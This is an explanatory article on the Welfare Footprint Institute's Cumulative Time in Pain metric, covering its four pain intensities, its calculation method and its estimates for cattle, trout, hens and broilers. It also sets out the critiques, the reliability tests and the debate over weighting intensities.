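# Cumulative Time in Pain: the Welfare Footprint Project's Measure of Animal Suffering

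## What the metric measures and how an estimate is made

Cumulative Time in Pain measures animal suffering as the number of hours an animal spends in pain at each of four intensities: Annoying, Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating. The scientists Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso developed it so that people who want to improve the lives of farmed animals could compare harms. They usually call it "Cumulative Pain" in their publications.

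Alonso and Schuck-Paim open *Cumulative Pain*, a 2022 preprint, by asking whether surgically castrating piglets without pain control causes more suffering than confining their mothers in gestation crates, stalls that hold a pregnant sow almost immobile. Castration is over quickly, while confinement lasts for months and is presumably less bad at any given moment. Someone who can afford to campaign against only one of these practices has to compare them, but older schemes for assessing farm welfare give little help because their designers did not set out to capture how long an experience lasts.

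The two founders come from evolutionary biology, epidemiology and animal welfare science, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Monthly Spotlight Welfare Footprint Institute*. Their method was first published as a tool for human patients. *Pain-Track* (Alonso and Schuck-Paim, 2021) proposed a way to chart how pain rises and falls over time, with a broken leg as the worked example. Their book *Quantifying Pain in Laying Hens*, published the same year, applied the method to farmed animals. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported their wider research. The Welfare Footprint Project has since become the Welfare Footprint Institute, a non-profit. Its forthcoming and much larger book on hens, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, has more than 60 contributing scientists and covers 140 separate kinds of experience.

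The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* says that the Institute subscribes to effective altruism "in the sense that matters for the work". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. The Institute accordingly decides what to estimate first by the number of animals affected, the lack of existing evidence and the chance that a practice could change. *The Welfare Footprint Framework*, also from the Institute, lists the full account of the method as under review at *Animal Sentience* and asks readers to cite a 2025 preprint in the meantime.

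### Pain and its four intensities

"Pain" here means any felt negative state, whether its origin is physical (an injury, hunger, heat) or psychological (fear, anxiety, frustration). Intensity means how unpleasant the state is for the animal at a given moment, not how large the wound is or how hot the air is.

The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* set out the criteria for each level. The main ones are these, with an example of each:

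| Intensity | Routine and enjoyment | Attention | Painkillers | How long an individual can tolerate it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | Unchanged; the animal still plays and socialises | Can ignore the pain most of the time | No effect expected | Continuously | Lingering discomfort in cattle that go back to grazing after a hot day |
| Hurtful | Still eats and forages, but does less; play stops | Can ignore the pain for a while, given some distraction | Typical drugs and doses work | Continuously | Chronic lameness |
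| Disabling | Most activity and most enjoyment stop | Can ignore the pain only very briefly | Only higher doses or stronger drugs work | Barely, with great damage to quality of life | A bone at the moment it breaks |
| Excruciating | Normal behaviour collapses | Nothing but the pain | May take anaesthesia or unconsciousness | Seconds | Scalding or severe burns |

The "seconds" in the last row refer to how long an individual would willingly tolerate the pain, but the pain can last far longer. Noise is a poor guide to intensity, at least below the top level, because prey animals tend to hide pain. Disabling pain is therefore usually judged by what an animal has stopped doing. The original 2021 definitions relied on things only a human patient can report, such as wanting to take a painkiller. Later versions replaced these with animal behaviour, such as whether piglets still play or chickens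 still dustbathe.

All four definitions assume that pain evolved as a warning. An animal that ignored a mortal threat to finish a meal would leave few descendants, so a greater threat should produce a stronger signal, which should take up more of the animal's attention and disrupt more of its behaviour. Behaviour that benefits the animal only in the long run, such as play, should stop first, and eating and fleeing last. If this is right, an observer can infer the intensity of pain from how much it disrupts behaviour. The assumption supports the order of the categories well, but it gives less support for any single case because some pain does not track danger. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Technical Definitions* notes that neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves, can be maladaptive.

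The method does not use the 0-to-10 pain scale used in hospitals. Alonso and Schuck-Paim object that people use the numbers inconsistently, and that the scale makes the step from 2 to 3 look equal to the step from 8 to 9, though nobody knows whether it is. The Welfare Footprint Institute adds that ratings cluster near the top of such a scale, leaving no room for higher ones. It also avoids the terms "mild", "moderate" and "severe", because people may call a condition severe based on how intense it is, how long it lasts or how many animals have it, and the method needs to keep these separate.

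The 2021 paper describes the named categories as divisions imposed on a continuum. With only four categories, differences within each one are lost, so an hour near the bottom of Disabling counts the same as an hour near the top.

### From evidence to hours

In the full procedure, the Welfare Footprint Framework, analysts first describe a farming system, then list what it does to the animals' bodies and perceptions, and then ask what the animals feel. In the Institute's example of a calf separated from its mother, the distress comes from the calf perceiving that its mother is missing, not directly from being moved to another pen. A disease without felt symptoms therefore adds nothing to the estimate, and neither does the loss of something the animal does not miss.

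For each experience, the analysts make a Pain-Track, a table with time across the top and the four intensities along the side. They divide the experience into segments in which the intensity should stay fairly constant, and estimate each segment's duration as a range.

A fracture of a hen's keel, the ridge of bone that anchors the wing muscles, illustrates the reasoning. Alonso and Schuck-Paim divide it into the break itself, an inflammatory phase and the slow formation of new bone. They estimate that the first segment lasts half an hour to two hours, because swelling takes roughly that long to begin. They assign four to seven days to inflammation and two to twelve weeks to healing, the latter based mainly on an X-ray study in which 85% of keel fractures took seven weeks on average to heal. They count only waking hours, which they put at 16 a day.

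The Welfare Footprint Project draws on an experiment with pigeons to estimate how intense a hen's pain is in the first days after her keel bone breaks. Pigeons with a surgically cut and pinned thigh bone and no painkillers perched less and lay on the floor more for two days, and explored less for all four days of observation. The changes on day one fit Disabling pain. A hen's broken keel is not pinned and may shift with every breath, so the Project infers that her pain stays intense for longer than the pigeons' did. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion about hens rests partly on evidence from another species and another bone.

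The next job is to turn evidence of this kind into probabilities. For each segment, analysts take every piece of evidence (behaviour, physiology, response to drugs, evolutionary reasoning) and rate it against every intensity as consistent, inconsistent, rejecting or unclear. A few rules govern what follows:

- One rejection is enough to give an intensity a probability of zero in that segment.
- Where the evidence supports two intensities equally, they share the probability equally.
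- Where it favours one without excluding another, the favoured intensity gets more and the other keeps something.
- With no evidence at all, each of the four intensities would get 20%, which leaves 20% for no pain. The Institute says it has never met such a case.

A 10% probability of Disabling pain can mean that one animal in ten suffers at that level, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that all of them do. The Welfare Footprint Institute accepts that its figures combine the two, and argues that the available studies rarely allow anyone to separate them. The expected number of hours is the same in both cases, but readers cannot tell from a small total whether every animal experiences a little pain or a few experience a lot.

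The rest is arithmetic. For any intensity *k*,

**time at intensity *k* = prevalence × Σ (duration of segment × probability of *k* in that segment)**

where Σ means adding up over all the segments, and prevalence is the share of animals that have the condition. Take the first segment of the human leg fracture, and suppose that it lasts exactly 60 minutes. Alonso and Schuck-Paim put the probabilities at 10% Excruciating, 70% Disabling and 20% Hurtful, which gives 6, 42 and 12 minutes. The other segments go through the same multiplication, and the minutes at each intensity add up separately.

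Analysts then multiply the result for an affected animal by the condition's prevalence to get a result for the average population member, a notional animal with the average burden of the flock or herd. If a condition causes 10 hours of Disabling pain in 70% of animals and none in the rest, the average member has 7 hours, although no real animal does. If a condition affects the same animal repeatedly, analysts must also account for the number of episodes, which the Institute calls "occurrence". Prevalence is often the least well-supported number in the estimate because direct data from commercial farms do not exist for most conditions in most species. Analysts instead construct a range from related conditions, known mechanisms or industry standards, and test whether the conclusion holds across that range.

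When an animal has several conditions at once, the standard practice is to estimate each one separately and add the results. An animal with lifelong lameness and lifelong respiratory disease, both Hurtful, would have twice as many hours of Hurtful pain as hours of life. The Institute recognizes that a strong pain can mask a weaker one, and allows for an adjustment where the data permit. It describes the unadjusted sum as an upper bound. That seems right when one pain masks another, but less reliable when one condition makes another worse, a possibility the Institute also raises.

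### A worked example: cattle in the heat

*The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) includes a Pain-Track and the ratings behind it, so a reader can follow an estimate from start to finish. The study covers 636 municipalities in five countries, all in the supply chain of Minerva Foods, a beef company that employs at least one of the authors. It assumes that the cattle are on open pasture without effective shade.

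One estimate covers cattle on a moderately hot day, with an apparent temperature of 30 to 35 °C, in a region where such days are not constant. It divides the day into an initial phase, an overload phase in which the animal's efforts to cool itself reach their limit, and a recovery phase. In the initial phase, the cattle breathe faster, look for shade and graze less. Because they still graze, their behavior is consistent with Annoying and Hurtful discomfort but not with Disabling, which therefore gets zero. During overload, they pant with open mouths, drool, stand still for long periods and stop feeding normally. In recovery, they gradually return to grazing.

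| | Initial phase (1–2 h) | Overload (2–3 h) | Recovery (1–2 h) | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 h |
| Disabling | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.2–0.3 h |
| Hurtful | 30% | 80% | 10% | 2.0–3.2 h |
| Annoying | 60% | 10% | 60% | 1.4–2.7 h |
| No pain | 10% | 0% | 30% | |

The Hurtful row is the sum of three phases. The initial phase contributes 0.3–0.6 hours (30% of 1–2 hours), overload contributes 1.6–2.4 hours (80% of 2–3 hours), and recovery contributes 0.1–0.2 hours (10% of 1–2 hours), for a total of 2.0–3.2 hours.

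The ratings determine the percentages less strictly than the rules imply. For the overload phase, Schuck-Paim and colleagues list seven pieces of evidence. They rate six as consistent with Hurtful discomfort, four with Disabling and only one with Annoying, yet they assign 10% to both Disabling and Annoying. They say that the exact values are subjective and that gaps in knowledge led them to conservative estimates, which may explain this choice. If they had given Disabling 30%, the day would contain 0.6–0.9 hours of it, three times their estimate.

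The same exercise is repeated for twelve other combinations of daily heat and year-round exposure, and each result is multiplied by the number of days of that kind in each place. Every unshaded animal feels the heat, so the calculation needs no adjustment for prevalence. The average is 58 hours a year of Hurtful and Disabling discomfort combined in regions of moderate risk, and 2,879 hours in regions of extreme risk, where cattle face heat stress on more than 300 days a year.

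Those large numbers depend on a judgement about habituation. Cattle in constantly hot places often react less to a hot day and seek less shade. The researchers attribute this to exhaustion rather than habituation, citing work on the gradual depletion of the body's means of coping, and assign such animals equal or greater discomfort. They may well be right, but the method normally infers more pain from more visible disruption, and here it links more pain to muted behaviour.

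The study uses the same figures to estimate the effect of shade, which it models by moving each day down one category of heat stress. In the regions of extreme risk, this cuts Disabling discomfort from 578 to 83 hours a year per animal. The study also estimates a net gain to the farmer of US$12–16 per animal, because shaded cattle put on more weight.

### Trout dying in air

The best-known estimate concerns a much shorter experience, the suffocation of rainbow trout taken out of the water. Many fisheries and fish farms still kill fish this way. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and others published the study in *Scientific Reports* in June 2025. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Unexpected global response to WFF study on trout slaughter and welfare impact* (2025) gives the result as 10 minutes of combined Hurtful, Disabling and Excruciating pain per fish, with a range of 1.9 to 21.7 minutes. The separate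 ranges are 0.41–5.67 minutes for Hurtful pain and 0.76–8.0 minutes each for Disabling and Excruciating pain.

Disabling and Excruciating pain have identical ranges, as one would expect if the analysts found the evidence for the two equally good and split the probability evenly. The review *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* is consistent with this. It reports that a Welfare Footprint analysis used seven lines of evidence about the first exposure to air and concluded that one of these two levels was likely. Intense pain, which combines the two levels, totals about 1.5 to 16 minutes.

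Newspapers did not distinguish between the levels of intensity. The Independent's *Some fish feel excruciating pain for up to 20 minutes after catch* applied "excruciating" to the whole combined range, although the estimate for that level is at most eight minutes.

The study also expresses the harm per kilogram of fish, as 24 minutes with a range of 3.5 to 74. Dividing the central estimate of ten minutes per fish by this figure implies a trout of a little over 400 grams, so a kilogram of trout involves more than two deaths. Converting from animals to product lets the Institute compare foods as well as farms. According to the abstract, which the Welfare Footprint Institute (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, electrical stunning could avert 60 to 1,200 minutes of pain, again including Hurtful pain, for each dollar of capital spending, though the equipment performs unevenly in commercial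 use. Slaughter may not be the worst part for the fish, since the Institute notes that crowding, transport and handling beforehand can cause hours or days of distress, which the ten-minute estimate excludes.

### Death and pleasure

The method assigns no negative value to death itself. Slaughter counts only through what the animal feels before it dies, so a killing the animal never notices adds nothing to the total. An early death can therefore lower an animal's lifetime hours in pain by shortening the time in which it could suffer. Anyone who thinks death harms an animal by depriving it of a future has to account for that harm separately.

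*Beyond Suffering*, by Alonso and Schuck-Paim, divides pleasure into four levels, Satisfaction, Joy, Euphoria and Bliss, defined mostly by how fully an animal engages with what it is enjoying. These are recorded in a Pleasure-Track, which works like a Pain-Track. The Institute does not subtract hours of pleasure from hours of pain, just as it does not merge the four intensities of pain into one total. Its reason is that no evidence establishes how much pleasure would offset a given amount of pain. People disagree even about whether any amount of pleasure could make up for something like torture, and a net score for a whole population could let the mild contentment of many animals cancel the agony of a few. There is also less evidence about good states, because most validated indicators of welfare concern injury and disease, so estimates of pleasure are less certain than estimates of pain.

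## What the estimates say about farm reforms, and how reliable they are

Campaigners for farmed chickens want egg producers to move hens out of cages and meat producers to switch to slower-growing breeds. The Institute has estimated how much pain each change would prevent. Both estimates support reform, but each depends heavily on a few judgements and patchy data.

### Hens in aviaries

A conventional cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. The main alternative is an aviary, a barn with litter, perches and nest boxes. The Welfare Footprint Institute compared the two over the laying phase, which lasts 40 to 60 weeks. It counted keel fractures, pecking injuries, thwarted behaviour, egg peritonitis (an abdominal disease and the leading cause of death) and the catching and transport of hens at the end of their lives. The intervals below come from the institute's *The Better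 Chicken Commitment*. The last two columns give the largest cause of pain at each level in a conventional cage.

| Intensity | Hours saved per hen in an aviary | Largest cause in a conventional cage | Hours from that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | 275 (180 to 370) | Cannot build a nest | 324 |
| Hurtful | 2,313 (1,200 to 3,400) | Cannot forage or explore | 2,240 |
| Annoying | 4,645 | Cannot move freely | 4,200 |

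Excruciating pain averages only two or three minutes per hen, mostly from fatal peritonitis, and hardly affects the comparison.

Thwarted behaviour accounts for most of the savings. The nesting figure is about an hour and a half of frustration a day, of which the analysts classed roughly three-fifths as Disabling and the rest as Hurtful. That comes to 324 hours of Disabling pain, more than the entire saving of 275. If aviaries remove the frustration completely, the other sources of Disabling pain must together be slightly worse there, which is plausible because more hens break their keels in aviaries. If hens without a nest feel Hurtful but never Disabling pain, aviaries would save no Disabling pain, though the savings at the two lower levels would remain.

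The case for aviaries is also weaker when the alternative is a furnished cage, which has a nest and perches. Compared with a furnished cage, an aviary reduces Hurtful pain by about 1,410 hours and Annoying pain by about 4,065 hours, with no clear difference in Disabling pain.

The Institute describes its figures as minimums. This must be true of the total pain in any one system, since adding a harm can only raise the total, but it need not be true of the difference between two systems. The analysis left out foot lesions and ammonia in the air, which may be worse in aviaries, as well as helplessness and induced moulting (starving hens to restart laying), which are probably worse in cages. The 275-hour difference is too low only if the omitted harms add more pain in cages than in aviaries.

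### Slower-growing broilers

A typical broiler, a chicken raised for meat, reaches 2.5 kg in 42 days. The slower-growing breeds in the Institute's comparison take 56 days. Companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment, known in Europe as the European Chicken Commitment, promise to use such breeds, give the birds more space and slaughter them less painfully. One concern is that the extra two weeks of life could add to the birds' suffering.

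The Welfare Footprint Institute found the opposite for the worst pain. Lameness, the most serious problem for the average broiler, is less common in slower-growing birds and starts later. Per bird, the reform averts:

- 33 hours of Disabling pain (13 to 53), a cut of about 66%
- 79 hours of Hurtful pain (−99 to 260), about 24%
- 25 seconds of Excruciating pain (5 to 45), about 78%.

Time in annoying pain, however, increases slightly. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* attributes this to the birds' longer lives, which include long stretches of minor discomfort.

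The interval for Hurtful pain crosses zero, so on the analysts' own assumptions, slower-growing birds could endure up to 99 more hours of it than fast-growing ones. If the interval covers 95% of a bell-shaped distribution, the reform has about a one in five chance of increasing Hurtful pain. The intervals for Disabling and Excruciating pain lie entirely above zero, so the estimated reductions in those two categories are the main evidence for the reform.

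The 25 seconds is an average over birds that suffer very different amounts of pain. A bird that dies of ascites, a build-up of fluid caused by heart and lung failure, spends nearly 40 minutes in Excruciating pain. Saving 25 seconds per bird is equivalent to preventing about one such death per hundred birds.

The omissions are less troubling here than in the hen study because the Institute considers the harms it left out (infectious disease, skin sores and muscle abnormalities) more common in fast-growing birds. But the evidence on slower-growing birds is limited. Their lameness rates come from experimental trials because nobody has published rates by severity from commercial flocks. The estimate also depends on how much later they become lame than fast-growing birds, which is poorly known.

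The parents of broilers fare much worse. Producers restrict the feed of fast-growing breeding birds so that the birds survive to reproduce, and the Institute estimates that the resulting hunger causes each female at least 2,000 hours of Disabling pain. Using slower-growing parents would prevent about 1,800 of those hours (1,700 to 1,900). If a company crosses a slower-growing line with a fast-growing one, some of the parents may still go hungry.

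### What slower growth costs

In *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare*, a comment in *Nature Food*, Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025) compared the welfare gain from the reform with its cost. According to Sentient Media, they found that slower-growing breeds avert 15 to 100 hours of intense pain (Disabling and Excruciating together) per bird, for about US$1 more per kilogram of meat. They also describe the reduction as "at least 33" hours, which is the central estimate from the earlier book. "At least" refers to the harms left out of the estimate, since the range starts much lower than 33.

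If the 15 to 100 hours are per bird, a dollar averts at least 6 to 40 of them, because a 2.5 kg bird yields less than 2.5 kg of meat and the reform therefore adds at most US$2.50 to its price. Some summaries instead give the full 15 to 100 hours per dollar. The estimated extra cost of a dollar per kilogram may be somewhat high. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* reports a separate estimate for six countries, in which costs rise by 18.5% on the farm and 19% after processing. A 19% increase equals a dollar only if a kilogram already costs more than five dollars.

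The published carbon costs are wrong by a wider margin. Slower-growing birds eat more feed, and Schuck-Paim told Burrows, in *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few paltry pence*, that this adds 1 kg of CO2-equivalent per kilogram of meat. At the European carbon price of €80 a tonne, this is €0.08 per kilogram, or at most €0.20 per bird. Dividing by the 15 to 100 hours of intense pain averted per bird gives at most €0.002 to €0.013 per hour.

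Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* gives a figure of US$0.00003–0.00005 per hour of intense pain prevented. For that to match the article's own US$0.09 per kilogram, each kilogram of chicken would have to save 1,800 to 3,000 hours of intense pain, but a fast-growing broiler lives only about 1,000 hours. The figure in Burrows, €0.0002 to €0.004, is closer but still implies up to 400 hours saved per kilogram. Neither article carries a correction. The practical conclusion still holds after recalculation, because the reform's carbon cost is about a tenth of the increase in the price of the meat. Only someone who valued preventing an hour of a chicken's intense pain at around a cent or less would reject the reform on climate grounds alone.

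### How far experts agree

These results depend on analysts' judgements, so it matters whether other experts would make the same ones. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, tested this. For Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, William McAuliffe recruited three animal welfare scientists who specialised in hens or broilers and had never used the method. He picked four of the Institute's estimates at random:

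- chronic peritonitis in conventionally housed hens
- fractures that such hens suffer during catching and transport
- fatal electrocution of broilers at slaughter
- heat stress in slower-growing broilers.

The scientists worked separately, without knowing who the others were. They could use only the references that the Institute had cited in the relevant chapter, and McAuliffe told them not to read the Institute's estimates. The study therefore measured how differently experts interpreted the same evidence, but not how much they would disagree about which evidence to use.

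Each scientist supplied ranges for duration and prevalence and percentages for the intensities. McAuliffe ran these through 10,000 simulated draws, took the middle 95% of the results as that rater's interval, and compared every pair of raters, counting the Institute as a fourth. His measure was the Jaccard coefficient:

**Jaccard coefficient = length shared by two intervals ÷ total length the two cover**

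If one rater's interval is 10 to 20 hours and another's is 15 to 30, the intervals share 5 of the 20 hours they cover together, so the coefficient is 0.25. It is 1 for identical intervals and 0 for intervals that don't overlap, however far apart they are.

The average was below 0.5 except where all the raters agreed or three of them agreed against the fourth. McAuliffe concludes that the raters' ranges for duration and prevalence were probably too narrow. Some disagreements were small even where overlap was low. The raters' intervals for electrocution overlapped little, but electrocution takes only seconds, so the gaps were tiny.

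The raters agreed more about the intensity of the two acute harms, electrocution and fractures, than about that of the two chronic ones, peritonitis and heat stress. For the chronic harms, they varied widely in how they used Annoying, Hurtful and Disabling. There may be less evidence for telling the levels apart in chronic conditions, or these three lower levels may be hard to tell apart in any condition. Either explanation casts doubt on the hen and broiler estimates, because nearly all the hours in them come from long-lasting harms at those three levels.

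The Institute's figures were generally lower than the others. Its total was higher only for fractures, by a small amount, and it used the Excruciating category more sparingly. This fits its claim to prefer cautious estimates. But the heat stress estimate covers the slower-growing breeds that the Institute's book recommends, so a low figure makes the reform look better. That figure could come from general caution or from a bias towards reform, and the study cannot show which. Independent raters would have to assess the same harm in both conventional and reformed systems to find out.

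The Institute told McAuliffe that it tries to be conservative about every system, and that it had favoured conventional farming by leaving out some harms that are worse there and by ignoring the possibility that barren surroundings intensify pain. Rethink Priorities points to a choice that counted against conventional farming. Caged hens often break several bones during catching, and the Institute added up the pain of each fracture in full, though it has since argued that simultaneous pains partly mask each other.

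The Institute now combines the assessments of several independent raters and gives new raters some training in judging their own uncertainty. Averaging should cancel out individual biases if they are random, but it won't do much to reduce overconfidence if most raters share it.

The test was small, with three raters and four harms. None of the harms was a thwarted behaviour, so it did not cover the judgements about nesting and foraging used in the cage-free result.

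### What the intervals leave out

The Welfare Footprint Institute calls its intervals "subjective confidence intervals". They reflect the analysts' own judgment and, unlike a poll's margin of error, are not calculated from a random sample. Rethink Priorities explains that the Institute usually gives ranges for duration and prevalence but does not directly model uncertainty about intensity. Instead, it divides percentages among the intensity categories and then treats those percentages as fixed.

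The nesting estimate of 324 hours of Disabling pain has a narrow interval, 286 to 362 hours. The interval covers doubt about how long the hen is frustrated but leaves out most of the doubt about how bad the frustration is. If the frustration is only Hurtful, the correct number of Disabling hours is zero, far outside the interval.

Raters can also seem to disagree when they do not, because each percentage combines uncertainty with real variation between animals. One rater might spread the percentages widely because hens differ, while another concentrates them on the most common experience. Rethink Priorities modelled uncertainty about intensity separately in its work on farmed shrimp.

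No experiment can settle such questions directly. The Welfare Footprint Institute accepts that nobody can yet validate an estimate of what an animal feels, and treats its numbers as hypotheses that gain support as evidence accumulates or independent evaluators reach similar estimates. Such agreement is weaker support than it seems, because experts who share a mistaken assumption will also agree.

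The Institute's best defence is that the alternatives have the same problem but make it harder to see. It cites a 2008 study by Bracke and others in which 24 experts scored the same welfare hazards and agreed very little, which it attributes to ambiguous labels such as "severe". With a Pain-Track, a critic can at least find the disputed number and change it, and the Institute provides online calculators for doing so.

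Poor data on prevalence are easier to fix. Most research on farm animals comes from northern Europe, often from farms that volunteered and may treat their animals better than average. Few studies follow the same animals long enough to show when a disease begins or how long it lasts.

### The 2026 dispute over cage-free housing

In *animal welfare has an evidence problem*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, matthes argued that the evidence for cage-free campaigns is mixed. The post relied mainly on death rates. In an industry-backed study of one commercial US farm, hens in the cage-free aviary died at more than twice the rate of caged hens. Many deaths were slow or violent. Vent cannibalism, in which hens peck at another hen's rear opening, accounted for 11.5% of deaths in the aviary and 0.7% in the cages.

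Defenders of aviaries usually cite a 2021 analysis of more than 6,000 flocks in 16 countries by Schuck-Paim and two co-authors. It found that mortality in aviaries fell as farmers gained experience, until it no longer differed from mortality in cages. matthes replied in a post that the most important data on this trend, from France, became noisy after the first few years, and that most datasets comparing the two kinds of housing showed more deaths in cage-free housing. matthes also criticised the Institute's estimates of hours in pain for omitting chronic fear and stress from attacks by other hens.

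Schuck-Paim replied in the comments that the American Egg Board had funded the study of the single farm and that the farmer had never managed an aviary before. She added that staff treated disease in the cages but not in the aviary, and that the aviary hens had grown up in cages without learning to perch. These objections seriously weaken that study. She attributes the wider pattern to the many datasets that compare mature cage systems with new aviaries, and to brown hens, which die at higher rates and are more common in cage-free housing. She expects higher mortality in the first flocks after a farm converts. This is a real drawback of the reform, because the first hens a campaign moves out of cages will live in those flocks.

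She also argued that mortality is a poor measure of welfare, because intensive systems can keep sick animals alive, while a predator may kill a healthy hen outdoors. She cited studies of fear in which hens from aviaries were calmer around people and unfamiliar objects. This evidence does not rebut the point about violence, because a hen can be calm around people and still fear other hens.

Lewis Bollard also defended the reform. He works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that has funded both cage-free campaigns and the Institute. He wrote that more than 50 studies and data collections had not settled the question of mortality, and that the drawbacks of waiting for certainty were too great. He gave rough weights to his reasons for preferring cage-free housing: 40% for a prior belief that nearly all animals like space and movement, 30% for studies of what hens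 will work to obtain, and 10% each for agreement among independent scientists, his experience of rescued hens and the weakness of the mortality data. He did not list the Institute's estimates of hours in pain, although they draw on some of the same evidence about hens' preferences.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the preference studies are stronger evidence against bare cages than against furnished ones, which in the European Union must include a nest, litter and perches. The Institute's figures show the same pattern. The case for aviaries is strong when the alternative is a bare cage, where a hen can hardly move or forage, but it depends much more on how well the farmer runs the aviary when the alternative is a furnished cage.

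Opponents of the egg industry have doubts too. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) argues that the switch has brought only minimal improvements and sometimes new problems. The reduction in pain per hen can also overstate the reduction per egg if more hens are needed to produce the same number of eggs. Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026) warn in *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* that restricting cages could require more hens and so increase the total number of deaths.

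### The next estimates

The Institute's forthcoming book, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, should fill many of the gaps critics identified. It covers life from hatchery to slaughter, including male chicks and breeding birds. The Institute's *Contribute to the Welfare Footprint of the Egg* lists infected feet, mites, ammonia, smothering and the loss of agency among the experiences under study, along with the pleasures of foraging and nesting. A fuller list will reduce doubt about omissions, but the contributors will still have to judge how intense each experience is.

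The Institute has also built AI tools that draft such estimates. Alonso and Schuck-Paim (2024), in *Can AI power the Global Mapping and Quantification of Animal Suffering?*, tested one on piglet castration. Its average estimates fell within the researchers' range for every pain intensity except Annoying. Single runs were less reliable. Of ten runs, three missed the researchers' range for Excruciating pain and five missed it for Disabling pain. Alonso and Schuck-Paim recommend averaging about ten runs. The agreement in this example is modest evidence of the tool's accuracy, because the Institute had discussed piglet castration in print since 2022 and the model's training data may have included its reasoning.

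The Welfare Footprint Institute's *AI assisted tools* tells users to label every output as an "AI-generated draft" and to have experts review it before any important decision. Drafts from these tools do not count as the Institute's estimates.

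## Whether hours of pain at different intensities can be added together

Even if analysts estimated the hours of pain correctly, a single figure for an animal's suffering would still require adding those hours together. This is difficult even for hours of the same intensity, because animals often suffer from several things at once.

### Harms felt at the same time

By default, the Institute adds the full duration of each harm, even when harms overlap. In *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*, Schuck-Paim and Alonso imagine an animal that lives for 60 weeks with an itch and mild thermal discomfort, both Annoying, and feels them only during its 16 waking hours a day. Each harm lasts 6,720 hours, so the total is 13,440 hours of Annoying pain, although 60 weeks contain only 10,080 hours.

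The total may also overstate what the animal feels, because attention is limited and a strong pain leaves little of it for a weaker one. In conditioned pain modulation, one painful stimulus also dampens the response to another elsewhere in the body, partly by triggering the release of the body's own opioids. Schuck-Paim and Alonso therefore suggest counting only the most intense pain when pains of different intensities coincide.

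The Welfare Footprint Project offers two provisional rules for adding simultaneous pains of the same intensity. The first is based on guesses about how much of an animal's attention each intensity takes: 1–25% for Annoying, 26–60% for Hurtful, 61–90% for Disabling and 91–100% for Excruciating. A second Excruciating pain could therefore add at most 9%, while two Annoying pains would add up almost in full. Under the second rule, a second pain adds half as much as the first and a third adds a quarter as much, whatever the intensity. If the animal in the example notices Annoying pain a quarter of the time, its 13,440 hours count as 3,360 under the first rule and 2,520 under the second.

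Most of that reduction is unrelated to overlap. The correction counts the time an animal spends attending to a pain, not the time it has the pain, so the itch alone would fall from 6,720 hours to 1,680. The correction would remove at least three quarters of all Annoying hours and almost no Excruciating ones, which is close to weighting the intensities. But Schuck-Paim and Alonso themselves warn that attention is not the same as unpleasantness. One mosquito bite might take a tenth of the attention of someone chatting in a park, and a dozen might take nearly all of it, without the bites becoming Hurtful.

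Nobody has measured these shares of attention, and data on which conditions occur together are scarce, so simple addition remains the default. Researchers must state whether each result includes the correction. The default probably overstates the benefit of some reforms. A caged hen that cannot nest, forage or move freely has all three frustrations at once, and counting each in full increases the estimated difference in pain between the cage and the aviary.

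### The case against weights

Adding hours of pain at different intensities requires intensity weights, which specify how many times worse an hour at one level is than an hour at another. The Institute declines to provide them. Its four categories are ranked by intensity, but nobody knows how much worse each is than the one below it. The Institute considers the uncertainty about weights orders of magnitude greater than the uncertainty about duration or prevalence.

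To illustrate the problem, it uses the example of an animal that spends exactly ten minutes at each intensity of pain. The weights are hypothetical and are set relative to Disabling pain, which has a weight of 1.

| Ten minutes of | Weight | Equivalent time in Disabling pain |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 1/1,000 to 1/100 | 0.6 to 6 seconds |
| Hurtful | 1/100 to 1/5 | 6 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Disabling | 1 | 10 minutes |
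| Excruciating | 10 to 1,000 | 1.7 to 167 hours |
| Total | | 1.8 to 167 hours |

Although the durations in this example are known exactly, the total varies about ninetyfold, and Excruciating pain accounts for between 90% and 99.9% of it. Small classification errors also change the total greatly. At a weight of 1,000, moving one minute from Disabling to Excruciating adds more than 16 hours.

A weighted total is also hard to interpret. Most people can picture ten minutes of Disabling pain, but 50 "Disabling-equivalent" hours could come from a few minutes of agony or from months of aching. The weights might also vary, because according to Schuck-Paim the ratio between two intensities could differ between a shrimp and a human and change with how long the pain lasts.

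### What human patients report

Humans can at least say which of two pains they would prefer. In *Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference*, Carvalho and colleagues (2014) asked 40 healthy women seven questions before their labour was induced, and again within a day of delivery. Each question asked them to choose between a more intense pain and a longer one, with intensity multiplied by time equal for both. The women preferred two hours at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, and 18 hours at 1 to two hours at 9. Fox News' *Women prefer longer labor over more intense pain, study says* quotes Brendan Carvalho as saying of the result, "Intensity is the driver." If the badness of a pain is proportional to its duration, the second preference implies that an hour at 9 is more than nine times as bad as an hour at 1, but the study gives no upper limit for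 that ratio.

Research on chronic pain gives ratios of a similar size, but they vary widely. Lai and colleagues (2005) asked people with back pain how many years of life they would give up to be free of it, and severe pain came out 12 times as bad as mild pain. Wetherington and colleagues (2014) used a similar method with chronic pain patients. Severe pain came out 6.5 times as bad as mild pain when patients answered on paper, but only 1.7 times as bad when they answered face to face. Such answers also reflect lost work and other social effects of pain that don't apply to chickens.

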